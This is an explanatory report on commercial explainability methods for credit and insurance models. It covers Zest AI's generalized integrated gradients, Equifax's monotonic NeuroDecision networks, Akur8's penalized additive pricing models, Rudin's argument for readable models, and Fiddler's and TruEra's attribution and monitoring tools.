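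In August 2017, ZestFinance and Ford's lending arm, Ford Credit, announced that a joint study had found machine learning better at predicting risk in car loans, and that Ford Credit was making plans to use it. A Ford spokesperson said the company had "no deal" to use ZestFinance's tools, according to socalTECH's *Ford Runs Study With ZestFinance For Credit Approval Efforts* (2017). A lender of Ford's size could learn from the study that machine learning worked and then build the models itself.

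### Explaining trees and neural networks together

Combining different kinds of model often improves predictions. A lender might train boosted trees and a neural network on the same applicants, then train another small network to merge the two scores. TreeSHAP works only on trees and integrated gradients fail on them, so neither method can explain the combined model. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that can. All five authors worked at ZestFinance, including John Merrill, the lead author, and Douglas Merrill.

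A lender that only adds the two scores together can do without the new method by explaining the trees with TreeSHAP and the network with integrated gradients, then adding the results. This stops working when the lender puts the total through a curved function. For example, lenders that want to approve a fixed percentage of applicants often convert the raw score to a rank. One extra point may move an applicant past many others in the crowded middle of the range but past very few at either end, so an input's share of the raw score is not the same as its share of the rank.

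Generalized integrated gradients follow a straight line from a comparison applicant to the declined one, as ordinary integrated gradients do. Along the smooth stretches, the method adds up the gradients. Where the line crosses a tree's threshold and the score jumps, it credits the whole jump to the variable that the threshold applies to. For a line from s to e, the share of variable i is

GIGᵢ = (eᵢ − sᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dα + the sum of the jumps at thresholds on xᵢ

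where the integral covers only the smooth stretches.

In an invented model, the risk of default is 0.4 times credit utilisation, doubled for anyone with at least two late payments. The smooth part could come from a neural network and the doubling from a decision tree. The comparison applicant has 20% utilisation and no late payments, so the risk is 8%. The declined applicant has 80% utilisation and four late payments, so the risk is 64%. Halfway along the line between them, utilisation is 50% and the number of late payments reaches two.

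| Part of the line | Change in risk | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 8% to 20% | 12 points to utilisation |
| Threshold | 20% to 40% | 20 points to late payments |
| Second half | 40% to 64% | 24 points to utilisation |

Utilisation receives 36 of the 56 points and late payments receive 20. If the line crosses thresholds on several variables at the same point, the method splits the resulting jump among those variables using Shapley's rule. Merrill and colleagues found that this happened at no more than a few crossings in a thousand, so the calculation stays manageable for models with hundreds or thousands of variables.

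Merrill and colleagues also gave a proof that theirs is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms. They concluded that its results are objective, whereas Shapley values depend on an arbitrary choice of how to represent absent variables. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because one of the axioms rules out Shapley methods from the start. It requires the explanation to depend only on the model's behaviour close to the line between the two applicants. Shapley methods score mixtures of the two, such as one person's utilisation with the other's late payments, and these mixtures lie away from the line. The proof also relies on the original uniqueness claim for integrated gradients, which did not hold up.

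Another weakness is that the method's results can depend on a software detail that has no effect on anyone's loan. In the invented model, late payments come in whole numbers, so the tree could put its threshold at 1.5 instead of 2 without changing any applicant's risk. But the line would then reach the threshold earlier, at 42.5% utilisation, and late payments would receive 17 points instead of 20. Shapley values computed against the same comparison applicant give late payments 20 points in both cases.

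The lender must also choose whom to compare the applicant with. In a ZestFinance patent application, Kamkar and Ward describe comparing a declined applicant with one approved applicant after another until a statistical test indicates that the average result has stabilized, so that the explanation doesn't depend on a single unusual person. The method doesn't settle whether the comparison group should include all approved applicants or only those who barely passed.

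The 2019 paper tested the method on public and artificial data, none of it from lending. In one experiment, a basic check that any sensible method should pass, the researchers added a third variable to a simple two-variable data set. The method assigned the new variable no credit when it was pure noise, some when it was half noise and half the correct answer, and all of it when it was the correct answer.

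In another experiment, more relevant to lenders, the researchers explained a neural network's raw score on forest data, then converted the score to a rank and explained the rank. The conversion leaves the order of the cases almost unchanged, but vertical distance to water rose from the ninth to the fifth most important variable. A lender could similarly get different reasons for the same refusal by explaining an applicant's rank instead of their score.

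### The company's tests of its explanations

ZestFinance told lenders that the other available techniques were unreliable. KDnuggets' *Four Approaches to Explaining AI and Machine Learning* (2018) compares ZAML's method with three of them: LIME, leave-one-out and permutation importance. Leave-one-out removes a variable and measures how much the score changes, while permutation importance replaces the variable's value with a randomly chosen one.

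Leave-one-out can overstate the effects of variables that interact. In the earlier example, an applicant with both warning signs had a 50% risk. Removing high utilisation lowers this by 30 points and removing the missed payment lowers it by 35, but removing both lowers it by only 45. The separate effects add up to 65 because the method counts the 20 shared points twice. In an early white paper, Zest AI compared four kinds of technique on boosted trees and neural networks, and described the existing ones as inaccurate, inconsistent and slow. The company ran that comparison itself while selling an alternative.

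*Model Explainability* (2025), Zest AI's white paper for lenders, describes a different kind of test. Its example is Marie, an invented applicant with a 58% predicted risk of default. The top reason for her refusal is recent delinquencies, a heading that covers three variables. The tester replaces her values for those variables with those of approved borrowers and scores her again, and her predicted risk falls to 27%. The reason counts as valid if her score consistently improves with different borrowers' values and recent delinquencies drop out of her top five reasons.

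Zest applied the test to one real lending model. For the eight reasons it reports, the average score improved by 15% to 53%, and the replaced reason fell by an average of 5 to 16 places. For recent delinquencies, for example, the average score improved by 28% and the reason fell by an average of 13 places.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Delinquencies would fall in rank under almost any method that compares Marie with approved borrowers, because giving her an approved borrower's delinquency record removes that difference between them. The improvement in her score shows that delinquencies hurt her, but not that they were a principal reason, because replacing another group of variables might have helped her more. To find out, Zest would have to replace the groups that the notice left out and compare the improvements.

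Leave-one-out would also do well on this test, because it essentially works by replacing a variable and measuring how the score changes. The white paper rejects that method as inaccurate for machine learning, but does not apply the test to it or any other rival method. It also reports only averages. The reason that fell least, past-due collection accounts, dropped five places on average, so some applicants' notices may still have listed it after the replacement.

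### The case against readable models

The white paper also tries to persuade lenders not to limit themselves to inherently interpretable models, which Equifax and Akur8 were selling. Zest AI argues that lenders already use computers and separate calculations to get reason codes from simple models. Even these models have a few dozen variables, some of them ratios, and an analyst cannot tell from the equation how common each value is or how much it matters in practice. The company also says that more readable models are almost always significantly less accurate, so lenders who choose them either approve people who cannot repay or turn away people who can.

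The argument about separate calculations is partly right. Even with a scorecard, the lender has to choose a comparison group, but it then finds the shortfalls by subtraction, which anyone can check. With a mixed ensemble, the lender must also decide what to put in place of absent variables and how to divide joint effects.

The white paper gives no figure or source for the loss of accuracy. It says that switching to machine learning raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% in many cases without added risk, but that is compared with the lenders' older models. In written testimony to Congress, Zest AI (2024) said its models use hundreds of variables instead of dozens, so part of the gain may come from the extra data. To measure how much accuracy a readable model loses, a lender would have to train both kinds of model on the same variables and applicants.

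The white paper is more convincing when it says that Shapley methods, unlike LIME, work from the model's own outputs or gradients instead of replacing the model with a simpler approximation. But a lender can still compute exact Shapley values using an unsuitable comparison. Zest goes further and calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain machine-learning decisions. In 2019, however, its own researchers wrote that a machine-learning model has no unique set of Shapley values, and offered generalized integrated gradients as the remedy. The white paper describes Zest's current technology as "proprietary extensions" of SHAP that keep its fundamental properties, but this description does not resolve the disagreement.

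*Unlocking the Black Box* (2025) gives the company some general academic support. It concludes that regulated lenders can feasibly use complex models with modern explanation techniques, although one of the two techniques it relies on is LIME.

### The turn to credit unions

Mike de Vere, who had joined as chief operating officer in May 2018, quietly replaced Merrill as chief executive in December 2019, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. The company began calling itself Zest AI around the same time, though ZestFinance remained its registered name. It cut 15% of its staff in March 2020 and ended its ties to BlueChip and payday lending.

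Its main customers became credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members. Unlike Ford, few of them can build their own machine-learning models, so a supplier that provides the model, the reasons for its decisions and the paperwork has more to offer them. VyStar, a credit union in Florida, became a customer in 2019. Its chief lending officer told the Los Angeles Business Journal that the software had increased credit-card approvals by 23% for groups protected by discrimination law and by 19% for other applicants.

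Some customers also became shareholders. VyStar and First National Bank of Omaha joined an $18 million round, and several credit unions took part in a later one, reported in FF News' *Zest AI Secures Over $50 Million from Fintech Investors*. Nearly two dozen credit unions set up a venture fund called Curql, and the head of one of them, Unify Financial, said it had joined the fund because of Zest. Customers that own shares have presumably looked closely at the company, but their endorsements are not fully independent because they gain when it sells more software.

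In December 2024, Zest AI received its largest investment, $200 million, from Insight Partners, a software investor from outside the industry that had invested in the company twice before. Zest AI (2024) said in its announcement that it had more than 500 active credit models and that its customers could expand lending by over 25%. De Vere told Fortune's Allie Garfinkle that he hoped to take the company public within three to five years (Garfinkle (2024), *Zest AI snags $200 million growth investment from Insight Partners*).

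Customers led another funding round in November 2025. Pulse 2.0's *Zest AI* lists major credit unions and Citi among the investors and reports totals of nearly 300 lenders and more than 650 credit models.

By August 2026, Zest AI (2026) was reporting more than 1,500 active "AI models", more than double its total nine months earlier. The increase is not a measure of growth in its lending business, because the earlier totals counted credit models and the company had since expanded its sales of fraud detection and LuLu, a generative AI assistant that answers lenders' questions about their loan portfolios. Bookings, the value of newly signed contracts, grew by 77% in the first half of 2026, though the company did not give the amount in dollars. New customers included Zions Bank.

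### What lenders pay for

Zest's customers appear to pay mainly for better lending decisions. The company's announcements lead with approvals, losses and the share of applications that lenders can decide automatically, and VyStar's executives praised the same results. When S&P Global (2023) interviewed VyStar's vice president of consumer lending, she was concerned about whether the model still worked as the economy changed. Ford was also interested in predictive power.

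Lenders need the explanations to get these gains because, according to the white paper, a lender cannot use the model unless it can accurately tell consumers what triggered a refusal. Without acceptable reasons, an American lender would have to give up the extra approvals or find a readable model that delivers them. The explanation software is therefore valuable even to a lender with no curiosity about how the model works. On its own, the software would probably be hard to sell at a high price, because any lender with data scientists can download the SHAP library for free.

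This gives Zest a strong incentive to produce explanations that lenders and examiners will accept, but a weaker one to improve them further, because a more accurate list of reasons does not bring the lender more good loans. Zest also builds the model, explains it and supplies evidence about the explanation for the lender's own model-risk file. A small credit union without modelling staff can do little to challenge that evidence. Zest's customer is the lender, not the applicant, who has the most to lose from a wrong reason.

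## Equifax and Akur8: models built to be readable

Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, restricts its credit models during training so that it can take the reasons for a low score directly from the model. Akur8, a Paris company, sells software that builds insurance pricing models out of curves and tables, which an actuary can inspect and change. Zest AI instead trains a complex model and explains it afterwards.

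### A network that moves in one direction

Two Equifax researchers presented NeuroDecision, a neural network with a monotonic constraint, at a conference in Edinburgh in 2015. If one input rises while the others stay fixed, the score can move in only one direction, which is the same for every applicant. Analysts set each input's direction beforehand from the data, so a larger past-due amount, for instance, can never raise a score.

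Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI in Practice*, describes how Equifax enforces this. An input affects the score along many paths through the network, and each path multiplies the weights it passes. With two hidden layers, the slope of the score for variable i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ bⱼₖ cₖ sⱼₖ

The sum runs over all the paths through the network, and a, b and c are the weights along each path. The number s is positive because the output of each unit rises with its input. If no product abc is negative, the slope cannot be negative for anyone. Analysts first reverse some variables so that all of them should push the score in the same direction. A penalty during training then removes the negative paths. This is stricter than necessary, since a network whose negative paths are always outweighed by positive ones is also monotonic.

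Some variables do not fit the constraint. In Equifax's UK data, borrowers who used around 10% of their card limit defaulted least, and the risk rose on either side. Miller therefore splits card utilisation into two variables, one that stops at 10% and one that starts there. An applicant at 60% loses points only on the upper variable, so the lender knows to cite high utilisation in the notice. Residential status has no natural order, so Equifax takes one from a logistic regression and applies it to everybody.

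Equifax ranks the reasons by changing each variable in turn to its best possible value and counting the points the applicant would gain, a method the industry calls "points below maximum". In a logistic regression, the gain is the variable's weight times its distance from the best value. In a monotonic network, the best value lies at the same end of the range for every applicant, so the reasons never imply that missing more payments would have raised someone's score.

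However, the constraint doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect among the variables that produce it. Equifax changes one variable at a time, so it can count a joint effect twice, as leave-one-out does.

Equifax can use SHAP to avoid the double counting. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues compute SHAP values for NeuroDecision by comparing the real applicant with an imaginary one who has the best value for every variable. The constraint then guarantees that no value counts in the real applicant's favour. This is still a post hoc calculation, and it measures how far the applicant is from a perfect one, although the decision depended on a much lower pass mark.

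McBurnett and colleagues also say that an explanation must not use any other consumer's data. Regulation B is less strict, since both methods in the CFPB's commentary compare the applicant with an average of other people.

### Equifax's comparison with unconstrained models

Six Equifax employees wrote that comparison, and Equifax sells NeuroDecision and holds patents on it. In their first test, they used a logistic regression to supply the reasons for NeuroDecision scores. Both models used the same 30 variables, but people who scored 400 on NeuroDecision scored between 348 and 563 on the regression. The main reasons differed in content or order for 95% of consumers. For one person, the regression's top reason was card utilisation, which was not among NeuroDecision's top four. This is good evidence against using one model to explain another.

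In the next test, on subprime car loans, McBurnett and colleagues trained NeuroDecision and an unconstrained network on the same 56 variables, using a sample of 200,000 consumers. They found that 99.79% of the reason codes differed in order or content. This figure is more dramatic than the previous test's but means less, because the two models make separate predictions and their reasons should differ. The figure is calculated as if NeuroDecision's list were correct for both.

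A better argument for the constraint is that the unconstrained network gave people higher scores for having larger amounts past due. When the researchers applied SHAP to it, the top reason code for one consumer was a high outstanding loan balance, even though that balance had raised the score. A more faithful explanation would not have helped, because the problem was in the model.

They found a similar problem with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, in data on 45,000 customers of a European lender. The model counted high loan payments relative to income in one applicant's favour. This comparison also favours Equifax, because the researchers left off XGBoost's option to impose the same kind of monotonic constraint.

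Equifax (2026) names two current products that use the constraint, Insights Score for Personal Loans and Insights Score for Auto. Lenders buy the scores, which come with reason codes. FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, has also developed a monotonic neural network, which it describes in *Trusted AI*.

### Why insurers have to explain the whole model

A lender explains a decision to the applicant after making it. A US insurer usually has to explain its prices to a state regulator as well, often before it can use them. State laws generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and a regulator's actuary may examine the pricing model to check. The actuary wants to see how the model treats every age, vehicle and postcode, so a list of four reasons for one customer's premium is of little use.

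Most insurers price with a generalized linear model, or GLM, which adds up weighted input variables as logistic regression does. In pricing, they usually turn the sum into a product by multiplying a base price by one factor for the driver's age, another for the vehicle, and so on. Kloese (2022), in *Generalized Additive Models*, a briefing for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), calls GLMs the industry standard. The NAIC's guide to reviewing predictive models then dealt mainly with GLMs, although the NAIC had added an appendix on tree models and planned one on additive models. Regulators can therefore review a boosted-tree model, but they know much better what to look for in a GLM.

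Colorado's 2021 law SB 21-169 forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other protected traits. The Colorado Division of Insurance implements the law through *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), which at first applied only to life insurers but has also covered car and health insurers since 15 October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of these data sources and models, record and justify changes, and monitor the models for drift. They remain responsible for models bought from vendors.

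The regulation also requires insurers to give people the information they need "to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision. That information is closer to advice than the principal reasons required by Regulation B, and a ranked list of attributions might not be enough. But an insurer can meet the requirement through its existing complaints and appeals procedures, so the rule creates little demand for new explanation software.

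Colorado has been slower to say how insurers should test for discrimination. It published a draft testing rule in 2023 but had not updated it by September 2025, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that on 10 June 2026 the state reissued guidance excusing insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until it adopts standards. Insurers' other duties still apply, and the first annual reports from car and health insurers were due on 1 July 2026.

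Other states have mostly followed the NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, a template that states use to set out how insurers should manage AI under existing law. It calls for a written programme covering governance, testing and vendors, and warns that examiners may ask for the documents. About half the states had adopted a version by late 2025. The bulletin does not require a particular method of explanation.

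These rules create work for governance vendors such as Monitaur, which sells insurers software for documenting and overseeing their models. An insurer can fill in much of a model inventory without computing any attributions. Explanation matters more to the actuary who must build and defend the pricing model.

### How Akur8 builds a pricing model

Akur8's co-founder and chief actuary, Guillaume Béraud-Sudreau, began studying AI for pricing at the insurer AXA, and has sold the resulting software through Akur8 since 2019. The software automates a slow part of the actuary's job. An ordinary GLM gives each variable one weight, so it models the effect of age as a straight line, but the real pattern is a curve. To fit the curve, actuaries traditionally added squares, cubes or age bands by hand, one variable at a time, and each change affected the rest of the model.

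Béraud-Sudreau (2022), in *Transparent Models with Machine-Learning*, explains the alternative. The program gives every age its own coefficient, and does the same for mileage, past claims and the other variables. With hundreds of coefficients, the model could fit random bumps in the claims data, so the program discourages differences between neighbours. It looks for the coefficients β that maximise

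log-likelihood − λ Σ |βₖ₊₁ − βₖ|

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data. The sum adds up the jumps in the coefficient between neighbouring levels, such as ages 19 and 20, and λ sets how heavily they count. For categories without an order, the program instead pulls each coefficient towards zero, which corresponds to a factor of 1.

In Béraud-Sudreau's illustration, the coefficient falls from 3.0 at age 16 to 1.7 at age 26. The penalty for a steady fall is the total drop, 1.3, however many steps it takes. Raising the coefficient for age 20 from 2.4 to 2.8, above the 2.6 for age 19, would increase the penalty to 1.7, so a bump like this remains only if the claims data strongly support it.

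The penalty also has more effect when there is less data. Suppose that two neighbouring ages have raw coefficients of 2.0 and 2.6 and the same number of policies, n, and that the program minimises half the squared error plus the penalty. The penalty moves each coefficient towards the other by λ/n until they meet. If λ is 10 and each age has 100 policies, the coefficients become 2.1 and 2.5. With only 20 policies each, they could move by up to 0.5, but they meet at 2.3 after moving 0.3, so the two ages get the same price. Under the principle actuaries call credibility, a group's own claims should count for less when it has fewer policies. *Penalized Regression and Lasso Credibility* (Holmes and Casotto, 2024), a peer-reviewed monograph for the Casualty Actuarial Society, sets out the statistical theory.

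The user picks a single value of λ for the whole model, guided by tests on data held back from the fitting. The fitted model is a set of factors in the same form as a GLM's. Akur8's *The truth about GAMs, GLMs and GBMs in insurance pricing* gives the example of an actuary who thinks the model underestimates the risk of young drivers. The actuary can raise that part of the age curve, which changes the prices. A boosted-tree model has no such curve. Software can plot the average effect of age across customers, but the effect on one customer may be quite different.

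Akur8 argues that insurers need this control because customers react to mistakes. If an insurer underprices a rare type of driver, its average accuracy hardly changes, but those drivers notice the low price and sign up in large numbers. The losses may take three years to emerge. The company also describes an insurer whose boosted trees performed suspiciously well. Modelling the same data with Akur8 revealed that the trees were using information recorded after the fact, which would not be available when setting a price. Akur8 does not name the insurer, but this kind of leak is a well-known problem, and it is easier to spot when people can see which combinations of variables a model uses.

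In October 2023, Akur8 presented its method to state regulators in *An Introduction to Derivative Lasso and Lasso Credibility*. It acknowledged that the method has no universal substitute for the p-values reviewers usually use to check whether a GLM's coefficients are statistically significant. Reviewers should instead ask whether the insurer chose a less smooth model than the tests supported, and why.

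Akur8 also advised them to be suspicious of models with many monotonic constraints, which can force a desired pattern on the data. Equifax imposes such constraints on every variable. Its customers are lenders, who have to give applicants reasons that make sense to them, while Akur8's are insurers, whose prices have to follow costs, including any that rise again among older drivers.

Akur8 (2024) announced a $120 million round led by One Peak, which brought its total funding to $180 million. In March 2026 it bought Slope Software, an Atlanta company whose product projects cash flows for life insurers, and so moved further into general actuarial software. Akur8 (2026) reported more than 300 customers in over 40 countries, including AXA, Generali and Munich Re, and more than 3,000 actuaries who use its software daily. These customers pay for faster modelling, but Akur8 can sell to them only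 if its models are readable, much as Zest AI needs acceptable reason codes to sell its software.

### Rudin's argument and the cost in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a separate explanation of a black-box model must be wrong in places. If it matched the original model everywhere, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. A person who relies on the explanation can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

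The argument is strongest against stand-in models, such as the one that produced the wrong reasons for 95% of Equifax's consumers. It is weaker against Shapley values, which need no stand-in. Even so, one number per variable leaves out most of what the model does.

Rudin also argued that readable models don't have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful variables, as in credit, many models usually predict about equally well, and she expected some of them to be simple. She therefore proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well. She was more cautious about images and text, though startups such as Guide Labs have since tried to build readable language models.

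Rudin drew an example from a 2018 competition in which FICO supplied data on home-equity credit lines and asked contestants to build a black box and explain it. Her team submitted a readable model instead. In an essay on the competition, Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin reported that accuracy differed by less than 1% between a deep neural network and classical linear methods, which was within the margin of error. The comparison used only one data set, with variables that FICO had already prepared.

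Equifax's tests give a wider range of results. The table shows Gini coefficients, which measure how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who repay. The scale runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect ranking. The UK figures are for loans from a later period than the training data.

| Loans | Existing scorecard | Unconstrained model | NeuroDecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK prime | 55.80 | 55.40 (neural network) | 56.49 |
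| UK subprime | 32.86 | 31.05 (neural network) | 30.45 |
| European personal loans | – | 42.4 (XGBoost) | 42.1 |

On the prime loans, the constraint helped, probably because it kept the network from fitting noise. On the subprime loans, NeuroDecision did worse than both the unconstrained network and the old scorecard, even though it used 48 variables and the scorecard used 13. Miller warned that this result might be unreliable, but it conflicts with McBurnett and colleagues' statement that NeuroDecision had beaten unconstrained networks in every such test Equifax had run. XGBoost's narrow lead on the European loans is hard to interpret because XGBoost used 80 variables and NeuroDecision used 30.

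A trial in Spain better isolates how much the constraint reduces performance. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) reports tests on three years of consumer loans from Sabadell, a large Spanish bank, under the supervision of the Bank of Spain. XGBoost improved on logistic regression by 3.5% on later data. With monotonic constraints, its improvement was 2.6%, so the constraints removed about a quarter of the gain. NeuroDecision improved on logistic regression by 2.0%, less than constrained XGBoost, which is free. Equifax had no commercial reason to publish that ranking, which makes it more believable.

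Even small differences like these can affect many borrowers. Equifax says NeuroDecision, with its 2.0% improvement, cut the rate of refusals by 25% while keeping losses within the bank's limits. If so, the further gain from unconstrained XGBoost might also be worth having, as Zest AI would argue. The lender would have to weigh that gain against the illogical effects Equifax found in the unconstrained models, some of which rewarded people for falling behind on their debts.

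The gap may be wider in insurance. Akur8 concedes that boosted trees can predict better than GLMs on past data, but gives no figure. It attributes part of the difference to the limits of building GLMs by hand. Researchers are also trying to narrow the gap. *Distill knowledge of additive tree models into generalized linear models* (2024) describes a method that trains a tree model, then uses its splits to build an additive model.

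A constrained model may still be hard to read. *AI FAQS*, from the financial technology research group FinRegLab, classifies a monotonic neural network as inherently interpretable, but nobody could work out a score by hand from a network with 56 inputs. A person can know the direction of each input's effect, but its size depends on the other 55 values. An additive model also shows the size, because each input's curve is the same for every customer.

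Adding variables weakens that advantage. Akur8 acknowledges that models with many variables often predict better but are much less interpretable, and it lets users cap the number. Even a small model is harder to interpret when its variables overlap. Béraud-Sudreau's ten-variable example has one curve for the driver's age and another for driving experience, but age and experience usually increase together. An actuary cannot tell from the age curve alone how much a customer's price will change over the next five years, because the customer will also gain five years of experience.

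## Fiddler and TruEra: from explaining models to monitoring them

Fiddler and TruEra sold explanations of models that their customers had built themselves. Unlike Zest AI and Equifax, which also supply the model, they had to persuade companies to pay for the explanation alone. Within a few years both had added software that monitors models in use, and they later moved on to checking language models and AI agents.

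### Fiddler's beginnings at Facebook

Krishna Gade, Fiddler's co-founder and chief executive, had worked on search and data systems at Microsoft, Twitter, Pinterest and Facebook. He started on Facebook's News Feed in 2016, when the company faced criticism over propaganda and fake news (Vanian, 2021, *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager’s ‘explainable A.I.’ startup*). Executives and product managers wanted to know why the feed showed a particular story. Gade told the investor Turck (2022) that the answer used to be "I don't know. It's just the model". One developer began building a tool called Why Am I Seeing This, and a full team later took over the work. It gave explanations to employees and eventually to users.

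Gade described the work as debugging. His engineers needed to know which version of a model was running, which input variables had the most effect, and whether the data reaching the model was faulty. Feature attribution provides only the second of these.

Gade co-founded Fiddler in 2018, and the company promoted its first product as an "explainable AI engine". Ankur Taly, who had co-written the integrated gradients paper at Google, joined to lead its data science. In a 2019 paper, Taly and his Fiddler colleague Luke Merrick recommended explaining a case by comparing it with each member of the comparison group separately before averaging the results, because the average can hide opposite effects. If income adds 10 points against half of the group and subtracts 10 against the other half, its average contribution is zero even though it matters in every comparison.

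Fiddler's software worked by testing a model repeatedly. For a loan model, Vanian reports, it changed details such as the applicant's salary and recorded the new prediction. Gade conceded that it was still often hard to explain how AI systems reach their predictions. If a customer had removed data on race for privacy reasons, for example, it was harder to test whether the system performed worse for people of color.

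### From explanations to alerts

Fiddler announced a $10.2 million funding round in September 2019 "to Make AI Explainable in Every Enterprise". In June 2021 it raised $32 million in a round led by Insight Partners, which later made the largest investment in Zest AI. Fiddler's announcement of that round emphasized explainability and "performance management" equally. By 2022 it was calling the product model performance management, a name Gade took from application performance management, an established kind of software for monitoring ordinary programs.

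Gade told Turck that Fiddler had found the demand for monitoring by talking to customers. Some were training models on Amazon's SageMaker service and trying to monitor them with Splunk, a tool for conventional software. Their engineers wrote their own programs to calculate drift, accuracy and attributions, and after a point this work brought the business no return. Gade said nobody was addressing how to monitor models after launch.

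One of his examples came from a financial technology company. An outside supplier sent it dollar amounts that looked a hundred times too large. The company's data engineers knew this and divided the amounts by 100 before storing them, so the model was trained on correct data. In live use, however, the model received the uncorrected amounts, so $20 came in as $2,000, and for 24 hours the model refused almost every loan.

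This mistake was in the data, so a faithful attribution would not have exposed it. The attribution might have correctly shown that the amount was the main reason for each refusal. Anyone who compared the live amounts with those used in training would easily have seen the mistake.

Gade's product demonstration combined the two kinds of software. The model used nine input variables to predict which customers would leave a business. When its predictions began to drift, Fiddler assigned 68% of the effect to one variable, the number of products a customer held. Most customers in the training data had one or two products, but many of the new ones had three or four. Gade then split the results by state and found that the change was concentrated in Hawaii, where the model was also much less accurate. The software could not determine whether customers there had really bought more products or a data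 feed had broken. The team would have to ask its business colleagues, and retrain the model if the change was real.

Attribution remains useful in monitoring because a variable can change a lot without doing harm if the model barely uses it. But the explanation is now for an engineer looking for a fault. If the software ranks the variables wrongly, the engineer loses some time. The same error in an adverse action notice would mislead an applicant about why a lender turned them down.

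Regulated customers also used Fiddler to validate models before launch. A bank can't easily test a new model on some of its borrowers, as a consumer internet company can with its users, and the bank's data scientists first have to convince colleagues in compliance. Gade also saw a growing market in audits, because companies were spending heavily on reports about their models for outside auditors.

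### Quantitative Input Influence

TruEra grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, where Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen worked on explaining automated decisions. In 2016, they and Yair Zick published Quantitative Input Influence (QII), a method for measuring how much an input variable changes a model's decisions, rather than just how the two correlate. Datta and Sen founded TruEra with Will Uppington in 2019.

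Their example is a moving company that uses a model to choose staff. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. Suppose half of the applicants are men, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women can lift heavy weights. A model that selects everyone who can lift will select 80% of the men and 20% of the women. A model that uses only gender, and selects all the men and only the men, will select 80% of the people who can lift and 20% of those who can't. Each model's decisions correlate with both inputs, although it uses only one.

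QII separates the variables by changing one and leaving the others alone. For an applicant x, the influence of variable i is

QIIᵢ(x) = f(x) − E[ f(x₋ᵢ, Uᵢ) ]

where f is the model's decision, x₋ᵢ is the applicant's values for all the other variables, and Uᵢ is a value of variable i drawn at random from the population. E stands for the average over many draws.

When the model that hires on lifting ability assesses a woman who can lift, her gender has zero influence, because replacing it with a random applicant's never changes the decision. Half of all applicants can lift, so replacing her lifting ability with a random applicant's cuts her chance of being hired from 100% to 50%, an influence of 50 percentage points.

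Quantitative Input Influence (QII) uses the interventional approach that SHAP's software later adopted. For variables that act jointly, Datta, Sen and Zick replaced sets of them together and averaged the results by Shapley's rule, a year before Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP. Like SHAP's software, QII can produce combinations of values that no real applicant could have.

QII can explain a difference between groups as well as a single decision. The model that hires on lifting ability hires men at a rate 60 percentage points higher than women. Replacing each applicant's lifting ability with a random person's eliminates the difference, but randomizing the gender field leaves it unchanged. A lender could use the same procedure to find which variables cause unequal approval rates.

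### Looking inside an image network

QII uses only a model's inputs and outputs. In 2018 Datta and Sen helped develop a method that examines the model's internal workings. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues measured the influence of individual units inside image-recognition networks. Each unit computes a number, its activation, as the network turns pixels into a label.

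Pixel attributions describe one picture at a time. A car's roof can appear anywhere in a photograph, so knowing which pixels matter in one picture reveals little about which matter in the next. A unit deep in the network may respond to roofs wherever they appear, which makes it a better candidate for a general explanation.

The method cuts the network in two at a chosen layer. The first part, h, turns an image x into activations z = h(x), and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output. The influence of unit j is

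χⱼ = E[ ∂g/∂zⱼ ], with the gradient taken at z = h(x)

A unit's influence is the rate at which the output changes when the unit's activation rises slightly, averaged over a set of images. The user chooses the images, which could be a single photograph or every picture of a cat, and the output to explain. To learn how a network tells sports cars from convertibles, Leino and colleagues used the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". They then traced the most influential unit back to the pixels that affected it. In most of the pictures, those pixels showed the top of the car.

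A highly active unit may have little influence on the output. If the output is 5z₁ + 0.1z₂, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 20, the second unit is far more active, but a small change in the first has 50 times the effect of the same change in the second.

To test whether influence picks out the right units, the researchers kept a few of them and switched off the rest. They used VGG16, a standard image network, and worked on a layer with 4,096 units. For each of five randomly selected kinds of object, they kept the units with the strongest positive and negative influence and asked the reduced network only whether a picture showed that object. They repeated the test with the most active units. The table gives the share of pictures of each object that the network recognized:

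| Object | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

None of the networks produced a false alarm. The best results used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% could match the full network. The improvement over the full network may be overstated, because the researchers chose the number of units that gave the best recognition rate and reported no test on new pictures. But they chose the number for the activation method the same way, so influence seems to be a better guide than activation to which units matter.

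The researchers also compared their method with integrated gradients by removing units or pixels in order of importance and measuring how fast the network's score fell. It fell faster when they removed units. A ranking of units averaged over a whole class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each picture, which was not true of pixels. This comparison favours the new method, because a layer near the output has already combined evidence from all over the picture.

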